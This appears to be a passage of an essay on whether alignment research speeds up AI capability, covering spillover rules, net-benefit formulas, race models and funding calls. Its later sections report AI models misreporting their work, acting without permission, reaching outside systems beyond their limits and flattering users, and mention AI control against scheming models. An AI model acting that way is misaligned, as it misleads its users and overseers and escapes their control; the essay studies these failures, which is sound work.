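| Trojans (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) | Attacks and defences are too specialised to transfer | No route given |
| Transparency, including interpretability | Its insights had not helped anyone to improve models | Researchers define it broadly enough to include studies of scaling |
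| Cyberdefence | Much of the work is engineering that leaves the underlying model alone | No route given, though attack tools would be a separate danger |
| Forecasting for political leaders | Much of this work is also engineering | Better prediction may amount to better reasoning |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Researchers can instil a disposition to cooperate | Training on games improves planning |

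Some alignment research avoids advancing general capabilities but can make models less useful. Adversarial training, in which an image classifier is trained on distorted pictures, imposed a heavy alignment tax by greatly reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures. Making models averse to gaining power could also make them less valuable, especially in war. Hendrycks records the criticism that no military would want such models without international coordination. This research is an exception to the claim that customers pay for alignment, so companies may not adopt it.

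The entry on transparency drew the most resistance. Hendrycks said he could not name a case in which interpretability research had made a leading model more accurate, and he challenged a critic to give one. Another participant suggested Hyena Hierarchy, a network design that might let models handle much longer texts. The paper that introduced it cites interpretability research, including work by Anthropic. The citations suggest some influence, but Hendrycks had asked for a case in which it was decisive.

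Transparency research may also have avoided capability gains because it has had little success. Hendrycks wrote that it had struggled to find a solid approach and had missed its own goals. A field that has explained little about models will not have helped anyone improve them. Its record is therefore weak evidence about how much successful interpretability, which Christiano expected to be useful, would add to capabilities.

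Hendrycks treats these classifications as subject to change. He argued that if robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capability researchers would take it up in large numbers, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

### Why commercial value does not count

Hendrycks accepts that safety makes AI more commercially useful, because people are more likely to deploy a system they regard as safe. Even a pure gain in safety could therefore bring dangerous AI somewhat closer. He does not conclude that researchers should avoid such gains, because he distinguishes general capability from commercial value. He also considers the effect on timelines very small compared with that of direct capability research.

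He adds that refusing every spillover "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would lead to conclusions almost nobody accepts. Any public discussion of catastrophic risk from AI draws attention to AI, which may bring investment. Someone who refused to hasten AI by any route would therefore have to keep quiet about the danger.

The argument that alignment is inseparable from usefulness therefore does not apply to his rule, because the argument's fourth step concerns a ban that counts usefulness as a spillover, while his rule counts only general capability. Besides the fix to the coding agent's dishonest reports, his rule would allow reliability tests, most robustness research and repairs based on interpretability, provided that general capability did not rise. It would still discourage preference training on a broad range of tasks, as well as truthfulness training that works by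 teaching the model more facts.

In practice the boundary is less clear. Hendrycks's list of general capabilities includes reasoning, planning and data compression, but also helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear instructions, which customers pay for directly. Christiano complained that people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. Hendrycks's list is more specific than that, but the complaint is partly fair because the list includes helpfulness.

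Hendrycks's view of InstructGPT is also hard to reconcile with his claim that commercial effects are small. He said that the project had made ChatGPT arrive sooner, made Google more competitive and caused billions of dollars to flow into AI. Much of that effect presumably came from people liking the product. If so, alignment research can have large commercial effects by making a model more useful. If the harm came instead from a gain in general capability, his evidence for that gain has to be the model's better instruction-following, since several of its other test scores fell.

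### Why a strict rule

Hendrycks told Christiano that the underlying goal is to improve the ratio of safety to capability, but he still wants researchers to aim for minimal spillover. He defends this with a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is the method people should use to choose actions. The two can differ, as when a surgeon whose goal is the patient's health follows a checklist every time because tired surgeons misjudge which steps they can skip.

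Hendrycks thinks safety researchers have similar reasons to distrust their own judgement. They are uncertain what their work will achieve, and they face strong incentives, increased by competition, to make models more powerful. Someone who wants to do an exciting capability project can usually think of a way it might help safety later, and nobody can yet check whether it will. Hendrycks complained that the field let researchers say "trust me" about their calculations and intuitions, which he considers very unreliable evidence in deep learning. Outsiders can check a measured effect on capability much more easily than a private estimate of the benefits.

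Hendrycks thought an explicit rule would matter most if the field grew to a large number of researchers. A few careful people might weigh each case well, but a whole profession under commercial pressure probably would not. He accepted that researchers would not always meet the standard and that he might be unusually averse to risk.

Christiano thought the question should be treated as quantitative. He said he does not generally believe that the ends justify the means, but he saw the proposal as "an application of deontology", or duty-based ethics, where most of the good arguments for deontology do not apply. He did not spell those arguments out, but common ones are that firm rules stop people from sacrificing individuals for a greater good and make people trustworthy. A researcher who publishes a safety method that also slightly improves general capability does not break a promise or single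 anyone out for harm.

Another common argument for firm rules, that people judge their own cases badly, does apply here. It is Hendrycks's main reason, and Christiano's reply does not answer it. The reply is stronger on how much safety a strict rule could give up. Such a rule would reject a project that promised a great deal of safety for a tiny gain in capability, and Christiano had not seen reasonable rough estimates that would justify that much caution. The rule might also introduce its own bias by making irrelevant research look attractive because it has no spillover.

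### The rule in funding calls

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning. The NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by raising their scores on ordinary measures of performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Applicants also had to define safety precisely for their system and explain how they would test for it.

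*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an announcement on LessWrong, said the call excluded research with high capability spillovers. A commenter correctly replied that the wording was narrower. The clause concerns how a project improves safety, regardless of what else the project does. In the invented example above, it would exclude the larger model, whose whole safety gain comes from better accuracy. It would probably admit the new training method, which raises accuracy just as much, because most of that method's safety gain goes beyond the trend. The commenter thought the clause might also admit tools that help capability more than safety.

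The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out much of the adversarial robustness work that Hendrycks considers nearly free of spillovers. NSF still found enough eligible work to award $10.9 million in the first round. A Harvard team, for example, planned to develop mathematical assurances that generative AI systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. Researchers in Illinois and South Carolina worked on ways for autonomous systems to learn safely.

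In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency included a similar clause in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, their joint call for a *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The call's list of *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes, "regardless of framing", projects that mainly improve performance at a task and treat safety analysis as secondary. This should make it harder for applicants to relabel capability research as safety research.

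The same funders treat commercial value separately. They will not fund product development, and they ask applicants why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. But in its list, the Cooperative AI Foundation welcomes foundational work that may later have other applications. A project can therefore make AI more useful, as long as companies would not have done the research anyway.

Schmidt Sciences took a looser approach in its own 2026 programme, which offers grants that can reach $5 million or more. Its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, excludes near-term product engineering but has no rule against gains in general capability. Reviewers look for a plausible argument that a project will meaningfully reduce the risks from leading AI systems. They can consider spillovers into general capability, but only through the kind of case-by-case judgement that Hendrycks distrusts.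 Neither 2026 call lists a measured effect on general capability among its selection criteria.

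## Judging research by its balance of safety and capability

People who reject the zero-spillover standard can still care how much a project adds to capability. On the differential view, a project may add some capability if it improves safety enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this as the general test, and Christiano accepts a version of it but weighs the two effects differently than they do.

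### The origin of differential progress

The idea began as advice about technology in general. *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, argues that people will probably develop any technology that is feasible and could make a great deal of money, because no ban across many independent countries will stop everyone. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the wild.

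Bostrom thought people could influence which technologies came first. He used the term "differential technological development" for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines should arrive before engineered germs. He thought advances that helped attackers and defenders equally were neutral for security, unless responsible countries made them.

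He also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point, and that having it early would help them deal with other threats. The differential principle therefore doesn't settle whether speeding up powerful AI is bad, which depends on how dangerous AI is compared with the threats it might protect against.

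Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote what they believed was the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*. Their working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), uses clean energy as its precedent, since governments have favoured low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from older ones. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), suggests delaying technologies that increase risk and favouring three kinds that reduce it: defences, safety technologies and less risky substitutes. People can apply the principle only if they can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

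An alignment method becomes part of the AI system it makes safer, and often makes that system a better product. A government can support solar power without helping coal, but a funder of alignment research has to weigh a project's effect on safety against its effect on capability. That calls for a rule about how much added capability is acceptable for a given gain in safety.

### Three rules and three projects

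Under the zero-spillover standard, a funder accepts only projects that add no capability, or almost none. A funder who follows the best-ratio rule prefers the project with the most safety per unit of capability. Christiano proposed a third rule, net benefit, in his exchange with Hendrycks. He would score a project as

safety progress − X × acceleration of timelines,

where X is the rate at which one trades safety progress against time. In support, he argued that one unit of safety with no capability is worse than ten units of safety with one of capability.

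Suppose a funder can afford only one of three equally expensive hypothetical projects. Projects A and B have Christiano's numbers, and C adds slightly more safety than B but much more capability. For simplicity, each unit of capability accelerates timelines by one unit.

| Project | Safety | Capability | Net benefit if X = 0.2 | Net benefit if X = 1 | Net benefit if X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
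| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 9.8 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 6 | 10.8 | 6 | −48 |

Under both the zero-spillover standard and the best-ratio rule, the funder chooses A. No other project can beat A's ratio, because A adds no capability. This would still be true if A produced only a hundredth of a unit of safety, which is the main weakness of choosing a single project by its ratio. Ratios make more sense for a funder who sets a limit on the total capability added across many projects and wants as much safety as possible within it.

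Judged by net benefit, B scores 10 − X and A scores 1, so B is better whenever X is below 9. C scores 12 − 6X, which beats B only when X is below 0.4. A funder therefore needs only a rough estimate of X to choose between A and B, but a fairly exact estimate to justify C.

The assumption of equal cost matters too. If ten projects like A cost as much as one B, they would together deliver the same safety as B without any capability, so they would be the better choice for any positive X.

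The trend test that Hendrycks and Mazeika use subtracts the safety gain that ordinary growth in capability would have brought anyway. If each unit of capability normally brings half a unit of safety, A gains 1 unit beyond the trend, B gains 9.5 and C gains 9. This is the same calculation as net benefit with X at 0.5, but here the 0.5 comes from comparing existing models and leaves out any harm from powerful AI arriving sooner.

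### What X stands for

X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. If both are measured in days, and each day of acceleration deprives the field of exactly one day's work, X is 1. If researchers achieve far more in the last months before powerful AI arrives, as Christiano expects, X is higher for a project that shortens that period.

X can also be negative. Bostrom's 2002 argument implies that an earlier superintelligence would make people safer, in which case acceleration is a benefit and C is the best of the three projects. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes a middle position, suggesting that another year of delay might still reduce the total risk because AI is probably the most dangerous single development ahead. But alignment research would eventually achieve less each year while the yearly danger from other technologies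 continued, so a delay of centuries would probably be unwise.

Nobody has measured how much safety progress would make up for powerful AI arriving a month earlier. That would require comparing the actual future with one in which it did arrive a month earlier, and safety progress has no agreed unit. Few people have tried to estimate it. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, an early proposal on the question, reported no thorough or systematic attempt and suggested that one to four people might spend up to two years on it. It also raised the suspicion that safety researchers were relaxed about advancing capabilities because they wanted to continue their own projects.

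In the economic model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), slower AI research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before AI reaches each level of capability, but it also exposes people to the dangers of each level for longer. Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous the levels are and how productive safety research is. The model's figure for that productivity comes from a judgement about the overall risk, because no direct measurement was available.

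*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same figure, 0.086 units of safety knowledge per month. At that rate, a year of research multiplies the danger at every later level by about 0.36, so losing a year would nearly triple it. That suggests a high X, but the model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows AI development. People who think the risk is much lower would have no reason to accept the figure.

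If X is not measured, anyone who wants to do project C can argue that X is small, which is the kind of self-serving judgement Hendrycks fears. Net benefit is still the best of the three rules for comparing particular projects, because it is the only one that counts both a large safety gain for a project and a large acceleration against it. But it requires honest users, or outsiders who can challenge the numbers.

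### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), often hears researchers say that their work advances capability but advances alignment more. He thinks most such work does more harm than good. In his view, the scarce resource is serial time, meaning the years needed for work in which each step depends on the last.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of those into five-year pieces and work on them all at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years fall into four chunks that take 25 consecutive years each. Different people can work on the four chunks at the same time, but adding people to a chunk won't finish it sooner.

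The whole job therefore takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers finish a year before it arrives. Now suppose that a project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI then arrives in 24 years, when each long chunk is still a year short of completion. The project has done nine-tenths of the work but caused the overall effort to fail. Its contribution also wasn't needed, since 180 people could have done the same work in five years, 21 years before AGI was due.

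The rule overrates this project because it counts every unit of safety as equally valuable. With 900 units of safety and two years of acceleration, the project has a positive net benefit as long as X is below 450. A funder can fix the rule by counting only progress that would otherwise come too late, but must then know which parts of the problem are delaying the rest.

Soares expects observing how current models behave to be mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, and work that needs new concepts to be mostly serial. He thinks the history of mathematics and physics shows that fields often build on subtly bad ideas until a new generation knows the subject well enough to see what is wrong and is young enough to start afresh. If alignment needs three such rounds, they could not fit into five years, however many researchers took part. For the same reason, he rejects the plan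 to build powerful systems quickly and then pause to study them. Many more people would want to work on alignment by then, but he doubts they would have much time left.

His argument does not support the zero-spillover standard either. He is much more positive about some theoretical work on the foundations of agency, even though it might advance capability. He thinks more of the alignment progress in this work is serial, and that the people who do it are less likely to publish record-breaking results.

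The example depends heavily on its dates. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years does no harm. If it is ten years away, the long chunks remain unfinished with or without the project. The two years matter only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Soares thought it would probably come sooner, though he expected more time in the futures where people succeed. Nobody knows how long the serial work will take, so any lost year might be decisive, but most would not be. Acceleration therefore adds some probability of disaster, much lower than the certainty in the example, to weigh against its benefits.

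### What fast AI agents change

Soares's 25 years reflect how quickly people think, argue and train their successors. AI agents have since cut some work from years to days, especially in mathematics and programming. Running more agents at once, like hiring more researchers, mainly speeds up the parallel part. But an agent can also work through a long chain of dependent steps much faster than a person, which shortens the serial part. At a hundred times human speed, 25 years of serial work would take three months.

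Agents can work this quickly where machines can check their answers. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a proof, so agents can try thousands of approaches and build on whatever succeeds without waiting for a person to read it. Some alignment research has similar checks. For example, a program can measure whether a new training method makes a model cheat less on a set of tests.

A proof checker is of limited use in the search for the right concepts. It can confirm that a theorem about honest agents follows from a definition of honesty, but it cannot check whether the definition captures what people care about. In the historical cases Soares has in mind, people took a generation to notice the subtle flaws in a framework. AI agents might produce a hundred frameworks in a week, but people would still have to work out which of them to trust. An agent that overstates its work on a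 programming task might also overstate its research.

The part of the work that machines can't check may be small and still take up most of the time. Suppose agents speed up 20 of the 25 years a hundredfold, while the other five consist of human judgement that nobody can speed up. The whole chunk would then take 5.2 years, and even infinitely fast agents would save only about ten more weeks. Fast agents have therefore greatly weakened Soares's assumption for work that machines can check, but much less for the conceptual work that worried him most. How far AI can take over that judgement is disputed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith wants people to try extremely hard to use AI labour on alignment, and also examines how automating the research could fail.

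Computing power may be a poor substitute for time. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that half of the normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half rises with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Quadrupling that share would make safety research only one and a half times as fast, and doubling its speed would take nine times the share. Under these assumptions, the argument about lost years can hold in a milder form, without a strict 25-year minimum.

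Relying on AI systems to do alignment research is also a new reason to care about the pace of development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers can use the systems at each level of capability for only half as long. If agents good enough to solve alignment would normally appear two years before dangerous systems, doubling the speed would leave them one year to do it. Faster progress in capability therefore shortens both the time that alignment needs and the time available. Acceleration does the most harm after these agents exist and before the dangerous systems do.

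### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

All three rules assume that a safety gain remains a gain after developers respond to it. Developers may respond by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, and suggests that RLHF may have had a similar effect by making companies comfortable enough to release more capable models.

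The post describes a simple model in which one developer chooses a level of capability, C, measured by how much the developer values it. S is the amount of safety work that others have done. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k, where k is the value of surviving without the AI. The developer maximises the expected value, e^(−C/S) × (C + k), by choosing C = S − k, or no capability if S is below k.

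The results below are for k = 1. In the last two columns, the developer cannot benefit from capability above 3.

| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

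With no limit, every increase in safety work makes catastrophe more likely. When safety work rises from 2 to 4, the developer triples capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61% to 47%. If capability had stayed at 1, the chance would have risen to 78%. With a limit, safety work helps once the developer has reached it, because the developer gains nothing more by taking more risk.

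So safety work backfires only if the developer prefers life without the AI to a catastrophe, and fear of catastrophe is holding capability well below the level the developer would otherwise choose. A commenter doubted that AI companies are currently holding back that much. The post's author agreed that they mostly are not, but thought this could easily change once systems offer enormous benefits at a large risk. Developers also take time to compensate for safety work, and it reduces risk until they do.

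### Races between developers

Competition gives developers another reason to trade a safety gain for performance. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), by political scientist Robert Trager, Bova and colleagues, lets users explore a race in which companies choose how much safety to give up for a stronger system. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model through a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company, but a few years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before. This happens because the companies have used the discovery to build riskier systems and compete harder.

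This cannot happen if companies are already pushing performance about as far as they can. Modeling Cooperation therefore concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because they have no caution left to relax. If companies are fairly careful, small safety improvements may lead them to take more risk, and only large ones are sure to help. Total risk can even rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Such a rise requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins.

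*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a model of races between countries, gives more weight to that danger. In the model, two rivals gain knowledge over time. In each period, each can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a rival's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that both would suffer. Each rival loses 1 if there is a disaster and e if the other wins the race, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the enmity between them.

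In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one rival is ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both rivals can hold back for now. If that risk is below about 17%, they always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes each deployment safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. Cutting the risk to almost nothing would make the race safe again.

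Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this result for evenly matched rivals. It holds when the weaker version of the technology is moderately effective and carries little risk once rivals understand it well, because otherwise holding back is unattractive. The result also compares the safest stable outcomes, which assumes that rivals coordinate on restraint when restraint is possible. Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous overall but safety improvements more likely to help, because bitter rivals deploy their most powerful technology anyway.

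The two models differ partly in how finely developers can adjust their behavior. In the race between countries, each rival has only a few options, so a small improvement can move it from restraint to full deployment. Companies that can adjust performance by degrees would probably respond more smoothly.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people's choices between safe and unsafe development and found that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. An idealised game is only weak evidence about companies, but it supports the concern that competitors who are losing will take less care over safety.

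Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled how cheaper computing power affects safety. In their model, safety grows with the computing power spent on it at a rate α, and performance grows with its own computing power at a rate β. θ is how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling all spending cuts those odds by about 16%. When θ is 0.5, it raises them by about 19%.

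The number θ expresses the dispute about separability mathematically. A high θ means a large alignment tax, while a low or negative θ means a small one or none. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ might be low when only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. If customers pay for alignment, developers who pursue performance have less reason to neglect safety.

Other models are more encouraging about safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that risk disaster only when their systems advance beyond a rising safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research. In their model, faster safety progress makes companies more likely to keep to a safe pace, but they may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

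All these models assume that developers respond to the actual risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this assumption will often be wrong. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will choose measures that satisfy those people, even if other measures would be more effective. Making safety easier to achieve then has a less predictable effect on the company's behaviour. Redwood Research also describes an effect that works against risk compensation. A reasonable developer that gains capability may feel less rushed and spend more on safety, although rivals soon pick up many of its advances.

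The net-benefit rule should therefore count only the safety that remains after developers respond. If they use up half of project B's ten units of safety by taking more risk, B scores 5 − X and beats A only when X is below 4, even before counting any further acceleration. The models don't measure how large this loss is for real alignment research, but they suggest that it is smallest when companies are showing little restraint. They also suggest that the same paper could reduce risk this year and add to it later, when companies have become more cautious.

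### Drawing the line by method

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that people should stop sorting research by its effects. He thinks alignment and capability are mainly properties of AI systems, and that applying the words to research causes confusion. Important discoveries often have unexpected uses. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars eventually found laws that apply to objects on Earth, and a breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too. For instance, techniques that help people catch an AI system's mistakes can also help developers produce better training data.

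Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Much of machine learning is neither alignment nor capability research in Ngo's sense, because it improves performance at narrow tasks and has little bearing on general AI.

Ngo would instead judge research by two features of its approach. One is whether it concentrates on a model's average behaviour or on its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and appear only when the model expects no one to notice. The other is whether it aims to make systems work, to describe their behaviour, or to understand the thinking behind that behaviour. He calls the last of these cognitivist science, after the psychologists who rejected the behaviourist view that science could study only outward behaviour. His examples form a grid:

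| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Building larger models | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Studying how training methods work | Helping people to supervise hard tasks | AI control (safeguards against models that may be working against their developers) |
| Science of cognition | Finding human concepts inside models | Working out the mechanisms inside models | Theory of idealised agents |

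Ngo defines capability research as work near the top left and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a spectrum between them. A researcher can place a project on this grid without knowing X or predicting who will use the results. The fix for the coding agent's false reports would fall near the top left, because it is engineering aimed at a common fault. Research into why a model deceives people only when it expects not to be caught would be much nearer the bottom right.

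The grid does not show whether a project is safe to pursue. MIRI worked on the theory of agents in secret because it thought the results might advance capability, yet Ngo places that theory in the corner he most wants to encourage. He also accepts that the placement of each field is subjective. His claim about priorities is that commercial pressure favours average performance, and that work on rare failures tends to happen only when someone makes it their main aim.

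A later review of the post by another researcher gives a stronger reason to favour that corner. It replaces the contrast between average and worst cases with one between fragile and robust methods. A fragile method works if developers can fail, correct the system and try again, while a robust one has to work when even a single failure would be unacceptable. The reviewer argues that fragile methods are often enough to advance capability but unlikely to be enough for alignment. Research on either kind can advance capability, but on this view only research on robust methods has much chance of solving alignment, which would justify that side effect.

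## Where customers pay for alignment and where they do not

Some people argue that if alignment makes a product better, companies will adopt it without a law or an appeal to conscience, and careless companies will have to copy careful ones. How far this works depends on which parts of alignment customers will pay for.

### Negative taxes and windfalls

AE Studio, the company that surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, argues for a negative alignment tax, meaning safety methods that also make systems more capable. On the usual view, the best possible tax is zero, where a safe system is at no disadvantage to an unsafe one. AE Studio thinks the financial incentives are so strong that companies will build more capable AI whatever safety researchers want, and methods with a negative tax would give them a commercial reason to make it safer. In the ideal case, such a method would remove the risk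 of catastrophe and improve capability so much that nobody could compete without it.

AE Studio's main existing example is RLHF, which it considers a crude first instance. Another is process supervision, in which developers reward a model for each sound step of its reasoning, not only for a correct final answer. AE Studio credits this method with making OpenAI's o1 models more capable and harder to misuse, although a reader pointed out that OpenAI's public documents did not confirm its use.

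The company also compares alignment to solar power, which cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. People once thought of clean energy as a luxury, and many places now choose it because it is cheap. But decades of research and public support helped make solar power cheap, at a time when few customers would have chosen it on price. If alignment follows the same path, somebody will have to pay for it before customers will.

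Others use the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to raise the company's profits within three to twelve months. If the company expects the same help but a net loss over that period, the investment is an "alignment tax". Because the period is short, a method that loses money for two years and then repays its cost ten times over still counts as a tax. A start-up about to run out of money would probably also see it as one.

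Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, is one example of a company whose customers pay for alignment. Its software breaks a research task into small steps that people can check, so that no single model has to produce the whole answer unsupervised. Customers stake their reputations on what they publish, so they need answers that are more than plausible. Because Elicit's whole business is selling a trustworthy product, it has no separate team for making the product trustworthy.

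A company can only choose among the methods it knows about. Start-ups mostly make small changes and watch the results for a month or two, and any company that finds a very profitable method has a reason to keep it secret. Someone who finds a profitable alignment method and publishes it can therefore change what a whole industry does. Governments and the public can also change which methods are profitable. Volvo built a brand on car safety, but AI companies have had more reason to avoid embarrassment than to compete on safety. Alphabet briefly lost $100 billion in market value after advertisements for its chatbot included a factual error.

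### Why profitable research can leave safety expensive

A reader of AE Studio's argument objected that it confuses the average effect of alignment research on how useful AI is with the difference in cost between the easiest safe, powerful system and the easiest dangerous one. Alignment research can make products better on average even if a safe system still costs more than a dangerous one.

Suppose a dangerous system would cost $100 billion to build and a safe one $130 billion. Alignment research then produces better training methods and more reliable AI assistants, which everyone uses, and the costs fall to $80 billion and $105 billion. The research has paid for itself, and the safe system now costs only slightly more than the dangerous one used to. But a company that cares only about cost will still build the dangerous one to save $25 billion, unless researchers close that gap.

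AE Studio accepted the distinction and replied that it was looking for methods that bundle capability benefits with safety, so that a company could not easily take one without the other. Few existing methods meet this condition. Developers can use RLHF to reward only helpfulness, for example. They can also have an agent think through an action's consequences before taking it. Checking whether the action will work and what it will cost makes the agent more useful, while checking whether it is ethical takes a little extra time. The technique as a whole is worth the time it takes, but a company can leave out the ethical check.

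Another reader asked what else the money could buy. If $1 million of alignment work earns a company $3 million, but the same money spent on capability would have earned $5 million, choosing alignment costs the company $2 million even though the work is profitable. AE Studio thinks some alignment methods may be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities, but a company has to find this out case by case.

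### When misalignment delays a product

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of faults in its alignment. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

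According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in areas such as "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work. Both faults matter to ordinary users. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) explains that someone who hands a task to an agent needs to know whether it will ask before doing more and whether it will report reliably on what it did.

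OpenAI's decision supports the view that customers want alignment, but no customer could choose between this model and a better-behaved one. OpenAI may have feared lost sales, but it was under public scrutiny too. One of its experimental models had accessed Australia's health system database, and its chief executive had just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, as the Milwaukee Sun also notes. Or the company may have thought that releasing the model would be wrong.

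The case also shows that a model can become more useful in one way while becoming less aligned. Customers dislike an agent that gives up early, and developers can train it to persist. But an agent that learns to finish even when it should stop might exceed its instructions or hide what it failed to do. OpenAI has not said that this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the model was less lazy and overreached more, which fits this explanation.

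Misalignment can delay research as well as sales. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer whose models stayed within their limits would have avoided that delay, so even a developer that cared only about capability would have some reason to invest in alignment.

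OpenAI also uses alignment to sell to businesses. Its page for corporate customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, describes the model released that September as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI tested the model on difficult office tasks in which an agent might reveal confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Because OpenAI designed the test and chose to advertise the result, the figures are weak evidence about how the rivals compare, but they do suggest that OpenAI expects businesses to pay for protection from accidents that would hurt the businesses themselves.

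### Users who prefer flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. Users often like it, but it is an alignment failure because the model's answers reflect what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. The small group of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

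Controlled studies suggest that milder flattery would have survived. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, people either considered imagined conflicts with others or discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

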